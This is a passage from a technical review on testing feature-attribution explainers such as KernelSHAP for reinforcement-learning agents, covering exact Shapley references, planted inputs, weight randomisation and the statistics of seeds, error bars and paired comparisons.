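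Their results follow the same $1/N$ rule as the 2024 experiment. When the background set grew from 100 to 1,000 patients, the variance of the attributions, summed over all 21 variables, fell by a factor of about 13. The rule predicts 10.

The advice differs mainly because Yuan and colleagues wanted stable rankings. They compared rankings with BLEU, a machine translation score, which they adapted to count how many neighbouring pairs of variables stay adjacent and in the same order within each quarter of the ranking. A score of 1 means that all of them do. The average score rose from 0.432 with 100 background patients to only 0.644 with 1,000. The test is strict, because a quarter with three variables scores zero if the last two swap places. A looser measure, based only on whether the same variables appear in each quarter, rose from 0.868 to 0.924. By both measures, the middle of the ranking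 was less stable than the top and bottom.

The two studies also tested different ranges, which overlapped only at 100 members, the smallest set that Yuan and colleagues tried and the largest that Engelhardt and colleagues compared with their reference. The results are compatible, because five states can be enough to show roughly which features matter even when 1,000 are too few to settle their exact order.

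Benchmark designers should therefore choose the background size based on the smallest difference between features that they need to detect. If the lander's attributions have to be accurate to about 0.01, the fitted curves imply a background of roughly 120 cluster centres or 1,800 sampled states, and ten episodes provide fewer than 1,800 states.

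## What independent reference can an explainer be tested against?

An independent reference does not use the explainer's approximations, so it can reveal errors that a larger run of the same explainer would share. A researcher can compute exact Shapley values on a small task or, on a larger one, replace the trained policy with a simpler function whose correct attributions follow from its formula.

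### Evaluating every coalition

For a fixed policy, state and background set, exact Shapley values require computing one average action per coalition. The table shows how much computation this takes with 100 background states. The times assume a GPU that runs the policy ten million times a second, which is plausible for a small network.

| Task | Features | Coalitions | Policy evaluations for one state | Time for 1,000 states |
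|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, Swimmer | 8 | 256 | 25,600 | 3 seconds |
| Hopper | 11 | 2,048 | 204,800 | 20 seconds |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah | 17 | 131,072 | 13.1 million | 22 minutes |
| Ant (27 features) | 27 | 134 million | 13.4 billion | 16 days |

Extra action dimensions add almost no computing time, because one pass through the network returns the whole action. Enumeration is therefore practical on every task except Ant, where one state takes about as long as 1,000 HalfCheetah states. Twenty Ant states are enough for a spot check and would take around seven and a half hours. The current version of Ant has 105 features, which is too many for enumeration.

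A smaller background set makes Ant more manageable. With a single background state, the computation takes about 13 seconds per Ant state, and the result can still be used to measure the error from sampling coalitions, as long as the explainer uses the same background state. Another option is to treat the four features that encode the torso's orientation as one, which cuts the number of coalitions to an eighth and keeps the orientation valid because all four are replaced together. The group then has a single attribution, so the explainer has to group the features the same way.

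On the smallest tasks, including LunarLander, KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition by default. SHAP's *Simple Kernel SHAP* notebook likewise describes KernelSHAP as exact for small numbers of features. Comparing default KernelSHAP with exact values on LunarLander therefore tests the software and not the sampling. To measure sampling error on LunarLander, a researcher has to lower the budget, for example to 50 or 100 coalitions. Hopper is only just small enough for the default to cover every coalition, with 2,046 coalitions that have some features visible and some hidden, and a default budget of 2,070 evaluations. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the default covers only 1.6% of the coalitions.

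Hopper shows why the software needs testing. It has 11 features, so under the ten-feature default described earlier, at least one probably receives an attribution of zero even when KernelSHAP has evaluated every coalition. Comparison with an exact reference would expose the missing attribution. Setting the option to 11 should avoid the problem.

The reference should share as little code with the explainer as possible. The SHAP notebook includes a short program that enumerates all coalitions, but it fits the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP, so a mistake in the weights could affect both. Applying the Shapley formula directly avoids the regression. The reference and the explainer still both call the policy, so an error there, such as forgetting to rescale the observations, would affect both equally. Checking that the coalition with all features visible reproduces the logged action helps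 guard against this.

Enumerating every coalition removes sampling error, but the result still depends on the rule for replacing absent features. The R package *kernelshap* enumerates by default for up to eight features, and its documentation describes the values as exact "with respect to the selected background data". Enumeration with marginal replacement therefore cannot show whether the researcher should have used conditional replacement.

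### Policies with known attributions

A linear policy is the simplest one with a known answer. Let the action be

$$a(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j,$$

and let $\bar x_j$ be the mean of feature $j$ in the background set. Averaging over the background replaces each hidden feature with its mean:

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\bar x_j.$$

When feature $i$ joins the coalition, one term changes from $w_i\bar x_i$ to $w_ix_i$. The change is the same for every coalition, so its average is too:

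$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\bar x_i).$$

For example, if the main-engine command has a weight of −0.6 on vertical speed, the current speed is −1.0 and the mean is −0.5, the attribution is −0.6 × (−1.0 − (−0.5)) = 0.3. The SHAP notebook runs this kind of test with four features and zeros as replacement values. KernelSHAP and the brute-force program agree to all eight printed decimals.

This test catches basic mistakes, such as swapped features, a wrong sign, or cluster centres weighted equally regardless of cluster size. Suppose 90 background states have a vertical speed of −0.2 and ten have −1.2. Their mean is −0.3, but replacing them with two equally weighted centres, one at each speed, changes it to −0.7. With the same weight and current speed as before, the attribution would be 0.18 instead of 0.42.

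If the centres are weighted by size, the error disappears. With $n_k$ states and centre $c_k$ in cluster $k$, and $N$ states in total,

$$\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}c_k=\frac1N\sum_k\sum_{x\in k}x=\bar x.$$

Even a single cluster would therefore pass the test, however much information it discarded.

A linear policy also hides errors from sampling coalitions. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the coalition outputs, which are exactly linear here, so any sample large enough to determine the coefficients gives the right answer. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions if its replacement state is the mean. The test therefore cannot rank these methods or show how many coalitions KernelSHAP needs for a real policy.

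An interaction between features makes the weakness of clustering visible. For the policy $a=x_1x_2$, marginal replacement gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(x_1-\bar x_1)(x_2+\bar x_2)-\tfrac12\operatorname{cov}(x_1,x_2),$$

and the same formula with the features exchanged for $\phi_2$. The covariance is taken over the background set. Weighted cluster centres preserve the means but lose the covariance within each cluster, so each attribution is off by half of what is lost.

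The two-feature lander policy from earlier, $m=-v_y(1-y)-0.5$, contains such a product. With one background state at height 0.8 and vertical speed −0.5, and another at height 0.4 and vertical speed −0.8, the exact attributions were 0.315 for height and 0.195 for vertical speed. Merging the two states into one centre at height 0.6 and vertical speed −0.65 gives 0.33 and 0.21. Both attributions are too high by 0.015, which is half the covariance of height and vertical speed in the two background states.

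Products of two features may still hide sampling error. Some explainers, including *kernelshap* on larger tasks, sample each coalition together with its mirror image, in which the visible and hidden features trade places. The fitted attributions then depend only on the difference between the two outputs. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1 for visible features and 0 for hidden ones, a product contributes

$$z_1z_2-(1-z_1)(1-z_2)=z_1+z_2-1,$$

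which is linear again. A test of coalition sampling should therefore include interactions among three or more features.

Such a test is possible even with Ant's 27 features. A researcher can divide them into three groups of nine, build a small random network for each group and add up the outputs. Shapley values are additive, and a feature outside a group has no effect on that group's network, so the researcher can enumerate each group's coalitions separately. This takes 3 × 512 = 1,536 coalitions instead of 134 million. The explainer receives only the combined function, which it must treat as an ordinary policy with 27 inputs. Running the test on logged Ant states keeps the real correlations between features.

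A good score on a hand-built function does not guarantee a good score on a trained policy, which may combine features from all three groups. If the sampling error is much larger on the enumerated Ant states than on the hand-built function, the function was too easy a test.

### Planted inputs

A planted input is an extra feature whose role the researcher knows. In the simplest version, the researcher adds random numbers to the observation and removes them before the policy runs, so their correct attributions are zero and any other value is an error. Removing the numbers is better than training an agent with them, because a trained network may end up with small weights on them by accident.

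da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that could serve as a test of this kind. Their task was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They added eight inputs to the usual four. During training, the extra inputs gave away the best action, and during testing they were noise. One policy received only the original four features, while the other received all 12.

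| Inputs the policy receives | Return with informative extra inputs | Return with noisy extra inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Four original features | 500 | 500 |
| All 12 features | 416 | 15 |

An explainer applied to all 12 features should give the extra inputs no credit for the first policy. For the second, it should give them substantial credit, because turning them into noise destroyed the agent's performance, but the test does not determine exactly how much. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues present a feature-importance chart as confirmation that the first policy uses only the original features, but it does so by design.

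The expected attribution of zero also depends on the replacement rule. The extra inputs reveal the best action during training, so conditional replacement would give them credit even for the policy that never receives them, while marginal replacement would give them none. Random numbers unrelated to the other features avoid this problem because both rules give them zero credit.

Planting inputs can change how the explainer runs. One extra input takes Hopper to 12 features and 4,094 partly visible coalitions, but SHAP's default budget covers only 2,072 of them. On the 12-feature CartPole observation, the default selection of ten features would automatically set at least two attributions to zero. A zero on a planted input is evidence of accuracy only if the researcher has turned this selection off and the explainer also gives correct values to the inputs the policy uses.

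### References for conditional replacement

Enumerating coalitions is not enough for a conditional explainer, because each average also requires the probabilities of all states that match the visible features. Researchers can list every state in a small game, as Beechey and Şimşek did for the code-breaking game Mastermind-222 to test their method, FastSVERL. FastSVERL trains one network to predict the average action from partly hidden states and another to output the attributions directly. Explaining the return requires a further network that predicts the expected return for each coalition.

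The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the average behaviour, the expected return and the attributions of the return. That bound still allows a typical error of nearly 0.1, which could matter for small attributions. Errors also accumulated when one network was trained on another's estimates, making it less accurate than a network trained on exact values. A benchmark should therefore score each stage separately.

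Convergence cannot substitute for a reference, as their larger games show. The smallest had at least 43 million states and the largest at least 280 billion. The loss of the network that predicts average behaviour settled between 0.0036 and 0.0038 in every game, but Beechey and Şimşek warn that this loss does not measure accuracy. For example, if an agent always takes an action in half of the matching states and never in the other half, the correct average is 0.5, and a network that predicts it perfectly still has a squared loss of 0.25. For the network that outputs attributions, a loss of zero would mean only that it had matched the first network's estimates, whether or not those were correct.

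On continuous control tasks, a researcher can generate artificial states from a distribution with known correlations. In the earlier Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.9, a conditional explainer given only sampled states should recover the attributions 1.1 and 0.9. Fitting the correlations to logged Hopper states would make the test more realistic, although a Gaussian would still miss hard limits such as contact with the ground.

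### Two meanings of ground truth

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (September 2026) distinguished ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about what the trained model does. The two can differ when a model learns a spurious relation. The framework evaluates explanations of the model.

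If a researcher builds a policy by training a network to imitate a linear formula, the formula's weights describe the training data. They are not an exact reference for the network, which may have learned a slightly different function. Exact attributions have to come from the function that the explainer receives.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested explainers on images, time series and tables of numbers. The tables are closest to a control task. They had three features, each limited to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and a label that depended on whether

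$$0.5\sin\frac{\pi x_1}{2}+0.25\sin\frac{\pi x_2}{2}+0.125\sin\frac{\pi x_3}{2}$$

exceeded 0.6. They trained a neural network to predict the label. To compute the reference attribution of a feature, they lowered it by one level, or 0.01, and recorded the change in the network's output. This avoids choosing a distant replacement value and keeps the altered input within the range of the training data.

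On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the plain gradient scored 0.980, integrated gradients 0.642 and KernelSHAP 0.601. This is weak evidence that gradients are the better explainer, because the reference favours them: lowering a feature by 0.01 is almost the same calculation as taking a gradient. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients used zero as the replacement value, so they estimated the effect of a different change to the input.

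Even with a known formula, the importance of each feature can depend heavily on how the feature is changed. At $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0.5$, lowering $x_1$ by one level reduces the weighted sum by about 0.00006, because the sine curve is flat there, while lowering $x_2$ by one level reduces it by 0.0028. Replacing $x_1$ with zero reduces the sum by 0.5, and replacing $x_2$ with zero reduces it by 0.18. So $x_2$ is about 45 times as important as $x_1$ when measured by a small step, but $x_1$ is almost three times as important as $x_2$ when measured by replacement with zero. Saturated actions would cause the same problem on control tasks, because a small-step reference would give near-zero importance to a feature that holds an engine at full power.

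For the images, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built on an earlier dataset of artificial birds and measured how the output changed when they removed a part, such as the wings. The earlier dataset's training images include birds with missing parts, so an image with a part removed resembles what the model was trained on. A control agent could similarly be trained with sensors that sometimes drop out. This would make its responses to hidden features easier to interpret, but it might also teach the agent to rely on different features. The benchmark would then test explanations of a different policy from the one normal training produces.

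### Randomising the network's weights

When no exact reference is available, a researcher can at least check whether an explainer depends on what the network has learned by replacing the learned weights with random ones and computing the attributions again. If the attributions hardly change, they probably reflect the input or the explainer's procedure more than the policy.

Huber, Limmer and André applied this check to agents that play four Atari games in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2022). The explainers produced saliency maps, which assign an importance to each pixel. For 1,000 states per game, Huber and colleagues randomised the network one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and compared each new map with the original using three measures of similarity. They also compared maps with reversed signs, so that a change of sign alone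 would not count as a real difference.

Most of the methods' maps changed as expected. The exception was Noise Sensitivity, a method designed for reinforcement learning, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. It blurs part of the image and sums the squared changes in all the action values. When Huber and colleagues measured only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights. Blacking out part of the image instead of blurring it made little difference.

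The mathematics suggests why. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the activations of the last hidden layer before and after blurring, and $W$ the weights of the output layer. The method measures $\lVert W(h-h')\rVert^2$, up to a constant. If the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $k$ actions, then

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert W(h-h')\rVert^2=k\sigma^2\lVert h-h'\rVert^2.$$

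On average, the random output layer only rescales the change in the hidden layer, so parts of the image that strongly affect that layer tend to remain important.

The same could happen on a control task if a benchmark sums squared changes across Ant's eight joints. Randomisation checks should therefore examine each action dimension separately. Huber and colleagues expect their finding about Noise Sensitivity to hold for other inputs when actions are discrete, but say the methods need adjusting for continuous actions.

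Passing the check shows very little about an explainer's accuracy. Huber and colleagues did not use it to tune their methods, because it only identifies those that "do not work at all". An explainer that returned fresh random numbers each time would pass because its attributions would change completely, and so would one that swapped the attributions for the lander's height and vertical speed.

Failing the check can also be misleading. LIME, which divides an image into patches and fits a simple model to their effects, scored as highly similar on one edge-sensitive measure. Huber and colleagues think this is because the patches, and therefore their edges, stayed the same while the attributions inside them changed.

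Attributions on control tasks have a similar problem. For a linear policy, each attribution is $w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$, and randomising the weights leaves the second factor unchanged. If the lander is falling unusually fast and everything else is close to average, vertical speed will probably have the largest attribution both before and after randomisation. A correct explainer would therefore appear partly insensitive to the weights. On the lander, the researcher can compute exact Shapley values for the original and randomised networks and check whether the explainer's attributions change by as much as the exact ones.

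### Physical intuition

Researchers often judge an explanation by whether it agrees with the physics of the task. On LunarLander, two different rankings have met this standard. da Costa Cunha and colleagues found that horizontal position was the most important feature, followed by vertical speed. They concluded that this matched domain knowledge because the craft has to line up with the pad. In one example from Qian and colleagues, described earlier, descent speed contributed most to the choice of the main engine, which also seems sensible.

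The two results do not contradict each other, because they explain different functions. da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained a model $f$ to predict the next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ and the action $a$. They measured importance as the average size of the gradient:

$$I_i=\mathbb E\left[\left|\frac{\partial f(s,a)}{\partial s_i}\right|\right].$$

This gradient describes how the simulated lander moves. The action is a separate input, so the gradient does not include any effect a feature has on the agent's choice of action. While the lander is in the air, shifting it one unit sideways shifts its next position by about one unit, so horizontal position has a large gradient even if the agent ignores it.

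Qian and colleagues' example explains a choice of action in a single state, made by the linear regression that imitated the agent. Their example is therefore not a suitable reference for attributions of the original agent's throttle commands.

da Costa Cunha and colleagues offered two further pieces of evidence. Their model predicted the lander's next state very accurately, with a correlation of 0.994, which supports it as a model of the physics. Their attributions also varied 68% less between similar states than random attributions did. But an explainer that returned the same ranking in every state would not vary at all.

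Physical intuition is still useful for spotting mistakes. If the leg contacts dominate the attributions while the lander is high above the pad, the researcher should check the code and the replacement values. But an agent may have learned a strategy that makes no physical sense. In the CartPole experiment, going by physics, the pole's angle should matter most, yet the policy with 12 inputs failed once the planted inputs became noise. An explainer that reported only the pole's angle would match intuition but miss why the policy failed.

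## What should be repeated, and what do the error bars then show?

Comparison with an exact reference gives the error of one explainer run on one set of states from one agent. Repeating the run shows only the variation that comes from what the researcher changed between repetitions. The table lists the sources of variation from innermost to outermost.

| What varies | What to rerun | What the interval then describes |
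|---|---|---|
| Sampled coalitions | The explainer, with new coalitions | Attributions in these states, with this background set |
| Background set | The explainer, with newly drawn background states | Attributions in these states, with backgrounds of this size from this log |
| Explained states | The explainer, on other states from the same episodes | The average over these episodes |
| Episodes | The frozen agent, from new starting positions | The average for this agent |
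| Training seed | Training, then everything above | Agents that this algorithm produces on this task |
| Training algorithm | Training with other algorithms | The algorithms tested |
| Task | The whole experiment on other tasks | The tasks tested |

A training seed is the number that starts the random number generator, which sets the network's initial weights and the agent's early exploration. The last two rows differ from the others because researchers choose algorithms and tasks deliberately. Since TD3 and TQC, for example, are not a random sample of algorithms, reporting results for each algorithm and task is clearer than putting an interval around their average.

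Engelhardt and colleagues repeated their background-size experiment five times and got very small error bars, but they list only one agent per task. Repeated runs on one agent all explain the same network. If that network relies on the leg contacts more than most networks do, all five runs will attribute high importance to them, but this consistency isn't evidence that other agents rely on them as much.

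Retraining can change attributions a lot. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) found that deep networks differing only in their random seed had different input gradients. Returns also vary between seeds, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". In 2018, Henderson and colleagues changed only the seed on MuJoCo tasks and got learning curves that did not overlap, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

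The sample size for any claim about an algorithm is the number of agents, so a thousand states from one lander agent count as one observation. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of language models, likewise treats each training run as one observation, however many responses the researchers sample from it.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose a researcher trains several lander agents, computes the importance of vertical speed for each, and finds a standard deviation of $s=0.10$ across agents. The same data can produce four different error bars.

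| Error bar | Formula | With 5 agents | With 50 agents | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | $s$ | ±0.10 | ±0.10 | How much agents differ |
| Standard error | $s/\sqrt n$ | ±0.045 | ±0.014 | Typical error of the average |
| 95% confidence interval | $t\,s/\sqrt n$ | ±0.124 | ±0.028 | Where the algorithm's true average probably lies |
| 95% prediction interval | $t\,s\sqrt{1+1/n}$ | ±0.30 | ±0.20 | Where the next agent probably lies |

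The multiplier $t$ is 2.78 for five agents and 2.01 for 50. It is larger for small samples because their estimate of $s$ is less certain. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that as runs are added, the standard deviation approaches a fixed value while the width of the confidence interval shrinks towards zero. Someone who wants to explain their own agent needs the standard deviation or the prediction interval, because that agent's value may be far from even a precise average over 50 agents.

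Unlabelled error bars are easy to misread. With five agents, an interval of one standard error either side of the sample mean contains the true average only about 63% of the time. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, quotes a 2024 checklist on which researchers are to state which factors of variability the bars capture and whether they are standard deviations or standard errors. In the 2024 SHAP experiments, the bars all show one standard deviation, taken across five explainer repetitions in the plots of error and across 100 episodes in the plots of return, and none of them include variation from retraining.

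### KernelSHAP's sampling variance

The innermost source of variation disappears on the lander, Swimmer and Hopper if KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition. On larger tasks it samples them, and Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, studied the resulting error. They split it into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2=\underbrace{\mathbb E\lVert\hat\phi-\mathbb E[\hat\phi]\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}+\underbrace{\lVert\mathbb E[\hat\phi]-\phi\rVert^2}_{\text{squared bias}}.$$

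Here $\hat\phi$ is the estimate and $\phi$ the exact Shapley values. Repeated runs reveal the variance, but they all share the bias.

KernelSHAP's bias is hard to derive because the regression multiplies two quantities that both depend on the sampled coalitions. Covert and Lee therefore built a second version that is provably unbiased and compared the two. Over 250 runs on one prediction from census data, most of the error in both versions came from variance. Averaged over 100 census predictions with 256 coalitions each, the original had a variance of 0.0007 and a bias that rounded to zero, while the unbiased version had a variance of 0.0208. The original is therefore the better choice in practice, although its negligible bias has been shown only empirically, on tabular data.

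Sampling each coalition together with its mirror image cut the number of samples needed by a factor of nine on average across four datasets.

Covert and Lee also found that the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ coalitions, which makes it possible to estimate the error within a single run. The researcher splits the coalitions into batches of size $m$, fits the regression to each batch separately and measures how much the batch results vary. The standard deviation for the whole run is then

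$$\operatorname{sd}(\hat\phi_n)\approx\sqrt{\frac mn}\,\operatorname{sd}(\hat\phi_m).$$

Suppose an Ant explanation uses 2,000 coalitions in 20 batches of 100, and the least stable attribution has a standard deviation of 0.04 across batches. Its standard deviation for the whole run is about $0.04/\sqrt{20}=0.009$. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest whole-run standard deviation falls below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. If that gap is 0.6, the threshold is 0.006. Since variance falls as $1/n$, the run should need about 4,400 coalitions in total. Their forecasts of this number tended to be too high early in a run and became more accurate as samples accumulated.

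The threshold is relative to the strongest features, so a feature with an attribution of 0.005 could still have the wrong sign when the run stops. The formula assumes that coalitions are sampled independently at random, so an implementation that always includes certain coalitions would need a different formula.

Rerunning the explainer does not always test what the researcher intends. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* notes that changing KernelSHAP's coalition seed has no effect when the method samples only some of the coalitions, so researchers should check that the coalitions change between runs. Small numerical differences can also hide changes in feature ranking. In the same study, five KernelSHAP runs on a credit dataset with 100 random background rows gave attributions that were close in overall distance, yet for one neural network the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons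 between two runs. Five runs make ten pairs, but these are not ten independent observations because the pairs share runs.

In that study, clustering the background reduced the variation between runs but often moved the results away from those for the full dataset. On the credit data, they were on average roughly three to eight times as far away as with random sampling. Small error bars can therefore come from a method that repeats nearly the same approximation each time.

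### Correlated states

A lander that is falling fast at one time step is still falling fast at the next. Its observation, action and attributions change little, so the second state adds little information. The standard error $s/\sqrt n$ assumes independent values, so it is too small for states from consecutive time steps.

The effective sample size is the number of independent states that would give an equally precise average:

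$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac kn\right)\rho_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ steps apart. If the correlation between neighbours is $\rho$ and fades as $\rho^k$, this is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

With 1,000 consecutive states and $\rho=0.95$, the effective sample size is $1{,}000\times0.05/1.95\approx26$. If the absolute attributions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.006, but the true value is about 0.04.

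Drawing the 1,000 states at random from ten such episodes is better, but the states are still not independent. All 10,000 states in those episodes are equivalent to only about 260 independent ones, so a random tenth of them cannot be equivalent to 1,000.

In a regular gait, states half a stroke apart may have attributions with opposite signs. This makes some of the correlations negative, so a signed average over complete strokes can be very precise. That precision applies only to the episode measured, because another episode may start differently or include a stumble.

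Differences between whole episodes set a further limit. If they account for a share $r$ of the variance, and the researcher draws $m$ states from each of $G$ episodes, then even states that are otherwise independent have an effective sample size of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Gm}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With ten episodes, 100 states from each and $r=0.1$, the effective sample size is about 92. Only more episodes can raise it above $G/r=100$, as with the background set.

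Researchers can avoid estimating all these correlations by resampling whole episodes and agents, a form of the bootstrap:

1. Draw agents at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the original experiment.
2. For each agent drawn, do the same with its episodes, and keep all the explained states from an episode together.
3. Recompute the score from these data.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

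A researcher making a claim about one fixed agent skips the first step. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) resamples training runs, computing its intervals from 50,000 resamples of 50 training seeds.

The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of agents. Five agents allow only 126 distinct resamples, however many are drawn, and resampling only the agents gives an interval less than two-thirds as wide as the $t$ interval. With so few agents, averaging each agent's results into one number and computing a $t$ interval from those numbers is safer. The spread between these averages already includes variation from states and explainer runs.

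### Explainer runs and agents

Suppose the importance of vertical speed varies between explainer runs on the same agent with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e=0.01$, and between agents with a standard deviation of $\sigma_a=0.10$. For simplicity, ignore the variation from states and episodes. With $A$ agents and $R$ explainer runs on each, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\operatorname{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{A}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{AR}}.$$

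Five explainer runs on one agent give a 95% interval of ±0.012 for that agent's importance, and 100 runs narrow it to ±0.002. But the agent's importance typically differs from the algorithm's average by 0.10, and more explainer runs don't reduce that difference. A researcher with only one agent cannot estimate $\sigma_a$.

For the average over agents, the intervals are as follows:

| Agents | Explainer runs per agent | Total explainer runs | 95% interval |
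|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | ±0.125 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | ±0.124 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | ±0.124 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | ±0.072 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | ±0.041 |

Increasing the number of explainer runs from 5 to 500 on the same five agents narrows the interval by less than 1%. Spreading 25 runs over 25 agents instead of five narrows it by two-thirds.

Training agents is expensive, so the best balance also depends on cost. If training one agent costs $c_a$ and one explainer run costs $c_e$, the most precise average for a fixed budget comes from

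$$R=\frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_a}\sqrt{\frac{c_a}{c_e}}$$

runs per agent. In this example, one run is enough if training costs 100 times as much as an explanation, and two if it costs 400 times as much. A second run is worthwhile in any case, because without it the researcher cannot measure $\sigma_e$.

The example's numbers are invented, but *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) gives evidence of the same pattern in models of online students. It compared five models trained with different seeds and five explainer runs with different seeds. Feature importances varied a lot between models and much less between explainer runs, which barely differed for two of the courses.

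*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* made a similar comparison and found that retraining generally mattered more on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while the explainer mattered more on two with about 45,000. Control agents train on large amounts of data, but they also generate those data themselves, so neither result shows which source of variation is larger for them. If $\sigma_e$ were 0.10 as well, five explainer runs per agent instead of one would narrow the interval for five agents from ±0.176 to ±0.136. Benchmark designers should therefore measure both sources in a pilot experiment before choosing how many agents to train and how many times to run the explainer on each.

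### How many agents to train

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how their confidence intervals changed with the number of seeds in *CRAX*, a safe reinforcement learning benchmark built on MuJoCo. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so the researchers used ten. This matches the $t$ formula, which for the same standard deviation $s$ gives an interval of ±2.5$s$ with three seeds, ±1.2$s$ with five, ±0.7$s$ with ten and ±0.5$s$ with 20.

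Ten agents can still be too few if some training runs fail. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN agents on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and about 5% of them performed very badly. A sample of ten agents has a 60% chance of including none of these, and the results then look better and more consistent than they should. In this case, about 20 runs were enough to capture the variation and 30 to estimate the average accurately.

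*RLDISCOVER* (2026) illustrates the opposite error. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, each training run either reached a return of about −130 or failed with exactly −200. Three runs happened to include two failures and averaged −178.6, while ten runs of the same method averaged −144.9. Plotting one point per agent shows such clusters, which an average with an error bar hides.

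The interquartile mean limits the influence of unusual runs by dropping the best and worst quarters before averaging. Patterson and colleagues warn that this can hide real failures, such as DQN agents on LunarLander that flew away. It would also hide an explainer's failures on one agent in ten. If a benchmark excludes agents that never learned the task, it should set the required return in advance and report how many agents it rejected. Its results then apply only to agents that meet the requirement.

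The number of agents also depends on the size of the difference the benchmark has to detect. For two separate groups of agents, the usual formula is

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

agents per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, applies this kind of calculation to a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 16 seeds per group, and detecting 0.02 takes about 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds.

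### Paired comparisons

Comparing explainers is easier than comparing training algorithms, because every explainer can run on the same agents. In this invented example, two explainers estimate the same exact Shapley values for five agents:

| Agent | Error of explainer A | Error of explainer B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
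| 4 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| **Average** | **0.100** | **0.116** | **0.016** |

Separate 95% intervals run from 0.042 to 0.158 for A and from 0.055 to 0.177 for B. They overlap almost completely because some agents are much harder to explain than others. The per-agent differences between A and B leave out that shared difficulty, and their interval runs from 0.009 to 0.023. This interval excludes zero, so A is more accurate on average despite the overlap.

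The gain comes from the correlation $\rho$ between the two errors:

$$\operatorname{Var}(B-A)=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B.$$

If the errors rise and fall together, pairing cancels most of the variance. By the sample-size formula, detecting a difference of 0.005 would take roughly 1,400 agents per explainer without pairing and about ten with it.

Pairing requires every explainer to use the same agents, explained states, background states and replacement rule. Sharing a random seed does not guarantee this. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents that share one global seed but have networks of different sizes. Setting up the larger network uses more random numbers, so the two agents start the task in different positions. An explainer that samples coalitions could likewise change which states are chosen later. The simplest remedy is to save the states and background sets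 to files before running any explainer.

If a benchmark also compares training algorithms, Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for the agent and the environment, so that the algorithms face the same starting positions.

Pairing helps less when the difference between two methods varies from agent to agent. *BAPR* (2026) compared a new training method with the standard algorithm SAC on a version of HalfCheetah whose dynamics change during the episode. Over five paired seeds, the new method's return was higher by 1,606 on average, but the 95% interval ran from 572 to 2,641. If explainer A is better on TD3 agents and explainer B is better on TQC agents, the average difference may be close to zero, and the benchmark should report the two groups separately.

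Comparing many explainers also raises the chance of a false finding. Five explainers make ten pairs, and the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate among them, leaving 0.5% for each. With five agents, this doubles the width of every interval. In the example, the interval for the difference between A and B would then run from 0.002 to 0.030, barely excluding zero. Choosing one or two comparisons in advance avoids most of this widening.

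## Do masking and perturbation scores rank explainers fairly?

A paired comparison can establish that explainer A reliably scores higher than explainer B, but the score itself may be biased towards A. Scores that alter the policy's input are particularly prone to this bias, because most explainers alter the input too. An explainer that alters it in the same way as the score has an advantage unrelated to the policy.

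*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven explainers using masking and perturbation scores on several tasks, including the discrete version of LunarLander. Which explainer scored best depended on how the score altered the input.

### The five XRL-Bench measures

Four of the measures use only the explainer's ranking of the features in a state. The benchmark alters the $K$ highest-ranked or $K$ lowest-ranked features, runs the policy again, and repeats this for every $K$. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

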